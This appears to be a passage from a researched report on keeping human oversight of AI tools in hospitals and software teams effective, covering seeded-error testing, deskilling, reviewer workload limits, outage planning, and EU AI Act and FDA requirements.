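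In radiology, the safest equivalent is to add an old scan with a known diagnosis to the reading list under an invented name, because missing a cancer on it harms nobody. Altering the AI's advice about a real patient is much riskier, even if the system is designed to reveal the change before the physician signs. The notice might not appear, and the physician may already have begun to act on the false advice or may still half believe it after being told.

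Software teams have an easier task because they can plant a fault in a copy of a proposed change and block that copy from release. Anthropic's experiment showed that approval prompts are just as easy to test safely. The main risk with seeded code is that a colleague copies it elsewhere in the project before anyone removes it, so the company needs a list of every planted fault and an automatic search for them before each release.

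#### Trust and attention

Seeded errors can make staff distrust both the tool and their managers. If a tool is wrong in 1% of cases and the hospital plants errors in another 1%, half of the errors staff see are planted. Staff who don't know this will think the tool is wrong twice as often as it is and may reject more of its good advice. Bainbridge warned against artificial failures for a similar reason. Telling staff that tests happen, and revealing each one straight afterwards, should reduce the problem.

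It makes more sense to report results for the whole team until there are enough cases to judge one person. Managers may also be tempted to rank individuals sooner, but chance can distort the ranking. Suppose 50 clinicians all catch 80% of errors in the long run, and each sees ten seeded errors. By chance alone, about six of the clinicians will catch six errors or fewer and look much worse than their colleagues. Disciplining them would punish bad luck and teach the rest of the department to treat the test as a threat.

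It is less clear that seeded errors keep people attentive. If a tool makes one serious mistake in 1,000 outputs and the organisation adds four seeded ones, staff will see errors five times as often, but still in only one output in 200. More frequent failures also did not clearly improve monitoring in the gauge experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. The feedback after each test may matter more than the frequency of errors, because it shows people that they have been missing them.

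Airports cannot easily test whether screeners who see more projected bombs catch more real ones, because real bombs are too rare. Much of this research also comes from one Swiss group around Adrian Schwaninger. A hospital could run a better test by giving frequent seeded errors with feedback to a randomly chosen half of its teams, then giving every team the same set of new errors without feedback. If the first group caught more of the new errors, the earlier tests would have improved its vigilance as well as measured it.

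### Practice without the tool

Seeded errors measure whether people notice mistakes, but not whether they could do the work without the tool. Aviation uses regular practice to maintain that ability. In 2013 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable, such as when workload is low. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), an opinion piece by a training specialist at a behavioural health provider, cites pilots who practise manual landings and argues that surgeons should stay able to finish an operation if a surgical robot fails.

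The comparison needs some care because the airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested were weaker at cognitive skills than at manual ones, and flying by hand on a clear day does little to improve cognitive skills. Endoscopists likewise need more practice at judging without an on-screen marker whether tissue is abnormal than at steering the instrument.

Hospitals have begun to respond, though there is more evidence that they are concerned than that their measures work. Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Dyrda (2026), in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, describes how Banner Health, a US hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before its trainees can use it. This is a sensible response to never-skilling, the risk that trainees never learn a skill,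 because a hospital can delay access to a tool much more easily than it can teach the missing skill ten years later. But vetting tools does not give trainees or experienced physicians practice, or show that they keep their skills.

No trial appears to have shown that practice without AI preserves clinical skill. VietNamNet's news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* says that no trial has shown any proposed remedy for deskilling to work, including requiring physicians to give their own assessment first. It is a weak source for such a broad claim, but the Polish, Japanese and Norwegian colonoscopy studies do not contradict it, because none tested practice without AI as a remedy.

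In the Polish study, endoscopists' unaided detection rate fell even though they did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If the software caused the drop, working without it on some days was not enough to prevent it. Practice on recorded cases might work better, because it would show endoscopists which growths they had missed.

Recorded cases also avoid harm to patients and take only an hour of staff time a month. Suppose CADe helps a clinic find an adenoma in three more of every 100 patients, and the clinic does 5,000 colonoscopies a year. If the clinic switched the software off one day in five, about 30 patients a year would leave with an adenoma that it would otherwise have found. The benefit of switching it off might justify this, but nobody has measured that benefit.

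Researchers could test whether such practice works by randomly assigning clinics that use AI to either monthly unaided practice with feedback or the same amount of training on something else. All the endoscopists would take an unaided test at the start and again after a year. The study should also measure their detection rate on real patients with the software off, since people may learn to do well on recordings without changing how they work.

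Software teams can practise more easily. A team can restore an old version of its program that contains a fault that once caused an outage, switch the coding agents off, and ask a developer to find the cause. No customer depends on the answer, and the team already knows it. Finding faults is better practice than writing routine code, because developers will need that skill when an agent produces code that looks right but is wrong.

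### Limits on review load

Practice helps only if people have time to use their skill. European airports let screeners look at X-ray images for at most 20 minutes without a break. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time, and that longer sessions would suit many airports. The rule is therefore a precedent for limiting how long people review without a break, but weak evidence for any particular limit.

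Workload may matter as much as time. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study that tracked airport screeners' performance using projected threats. When workload was high, their detection rate began to fall after ten minutes. The initial drop was 2%, but the decline became steeper as the shift went on. Screeners see an image every few seconds and cannot choose the pace, whereas code reviewers can take breaks, so the ten-minute figure should not be applied directly to code review.

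A software team can base its limit on how much code its reviewers can read carefully. Suppose a developer can carefully read 300 lines an hour for two hours a day. That is 600 lines, or about ten median-sized changes at the company that He and colleagues studied. If the developer's agents produce 5,000 lines a day, the developer cannot review everything carefully. The team can slow the agents down, require smaller changes, or decide which changes a person will not read. If it does none of these, tired reviewers will skim whatever arrives last.

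Choosing what people review by risk is the most promising of these methods, and it cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% in the MASAI trial. A software team could reserve human review for changes to payments, passwords and stored data, and leave small changes to a well-tested screen layout to automatic checks. The team would also need to plant errors in the low-risk group to find out whether its sorting is wrong.

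Some developers already work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that let an automatic check decide most of what Claude Code may do. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built a similar system that approved about 90% of actions automatically and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He still reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, who works on cloud systems at the payroll company Gusto, approves each action by hand when the agent can change live infrastructure.

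Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, and they do not include a catch rate. In Gusto's own analysis, the automatic check blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that it was useful. But some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, and the figure does not count dangerous actions that the check let through.

### Planning for outages

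A limit on review load also has to hold when the tool stops working. At the event Tanner covered, Eric Poon of Duke Health said that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". That discomfort is reasonable if staff numbers depend on the AI. At MASAI's rates, a screening programme that lost its software and went back to two radiologists per mammogram would need about 79% more readings. Individual skill could not make up for that, so the programme would have to postpone some screening or accept one reader for more women.

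An outage plan should therefore list which work continues, which can wait and who can do the urgent work without the software. A hospital might keep reading emergency scans and delay routine ones. The hospital also has to test the plan with the software switched off, because lost skills can otherwise go unnoticed. The Finnish company discovered what its accountants had forgotten only after the software was gone.

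When an agent is unavailable, developers can usually put off their work until it returns, but not if a live service has failed. If the agent runs on the same cloud provider as the service, one outage may take down both, and the developer on duty will have to find the fault without the agent. The team therefore needs at least one person on each shift who understands the system, and written instructions that people can follow without an agent.

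A tool that keeps running but becomes less accurate is more dangerous than one that stops, because an outage is obvious. The heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues showed that staff may not notice the decline. A hospital could therefore regularly test the tool on old cases with known answers and switch it off when its accuracy falls below a set level.

### What EU and US rules require

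Article 14 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that hospitals will mainly count as "deployers", organisations that use an AI system rather than make it, and will have to inform staff about the requirements for human oversight.

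None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems in the first group that are on the market before 2 December 2027 have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

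Most image-reading software falls under the later date because it is a medical device. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms that AI covered by the medical device rules has until 2 August 2028. The rules may change again before then. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that in December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. Neither proposal is law yet.

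The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats much medical software as a device, but Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which has four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information such as test results and guidelines, and it must support a professional's decision with recommendations. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

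Automation bias matters for the last condition because the FDA expects the bias to be stronger when an urgent decision leaves the user no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore does not qualify. For example, the agency does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, but the program remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

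A proper review takes enough time, but the evidence suggests that time alone is not sufficient. Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had more than ten minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice. CORA's citations, roughly the kind of support the FDA recommends, may have made some wrong answers more convincing. The FDA's condition is that physicians can review the advice, whether or not they actually do. This matters because exempt software does not go through the FDA's review of devices, which leaves the physician as one of the main safeguards. The FDA says that developers may sometimes need to test usability to see whether they meet the condition, and such a test could include seeded errors.

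The FDA's guidance is not legally binding. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the January revision keeps many of the existing policies, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

Neither set of rules does much for programmers, as this rough summary shows.

| Tool | Article 14 of the EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
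|---|---|---|
| CADe for colonoscopy or mammography | Yes, from August 2028 | Remains a regulated device |
| Software that suggests treatments from a patient's record | If it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Exempt if it meets all four conditions |
| General chatbot that a physician consults | Usually not, unless its developer intends it for medical use | Depends on its intended use |
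| Coding assistant or agent | Not merely for writing code | Does not apply |

A company that uses an agent to write software for a medical device still has to show that the device is safe, but that duty concerns the finished product. The EU's AI literacy rule does cover software companies, since it applies to every organisation that uses AI. It used to require them to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but since the 2026 regulation they only have to take measures that support staff in learning about it. A 20-hour course did little to protect physicians from flawed advice, so even the stricter version might not have made developers much better at catching errors.

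### Responsibility without scrutiny

Naming a human supervisor can change who takes the blame without making anyone check the AI's work more closely. Michelle Mello raises part of this problem when she asks whether it is fair to hold a physician responsible for an AI's error after it has given 20 correct answers. Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to sign 240 AI-drafted reports in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each without a break. If 1% of the drafts contain a serious error and the radiologist catches 30% of those, an average of 1.7 reports with serious errors go out each day under the radiologist's signature. The radiologist gets the complaints even though the hospital benefits from the extra output.

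Responsibility gives people a reason to check, but it isn't always enough. Kunsman told Vorwerck that he approved risky actions by hand partly because "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens". Unlike the radiologist with 240 reports, he could choose when to slow down. Neither driver in the two Ford crashes braked, although both were responsible for watching the road and had their own lives at stake.

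Blaming the supervisor may make the organisation less careful. If the radiologist takes the blame for a missed error, the hospital has less reason to pay for a second radiologist or a slower schedule. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, if a reviewer approves a faulty change after the number of changes has tripled, the executive who set the higher output target is at least partly responsible.

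The EU AI Act partly answers this objection by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But it sets no minimum catch rate or maximum workload, so a hospital could probably appoint a well-trained radiologist with the authority to override the AI, yet allow them only two minutes per report. To show that the appointment adds scrutiny, the hospital would have to measure how many seeded errors the radiologist catches on an ordinary working day, with all 240 reports in the queue.
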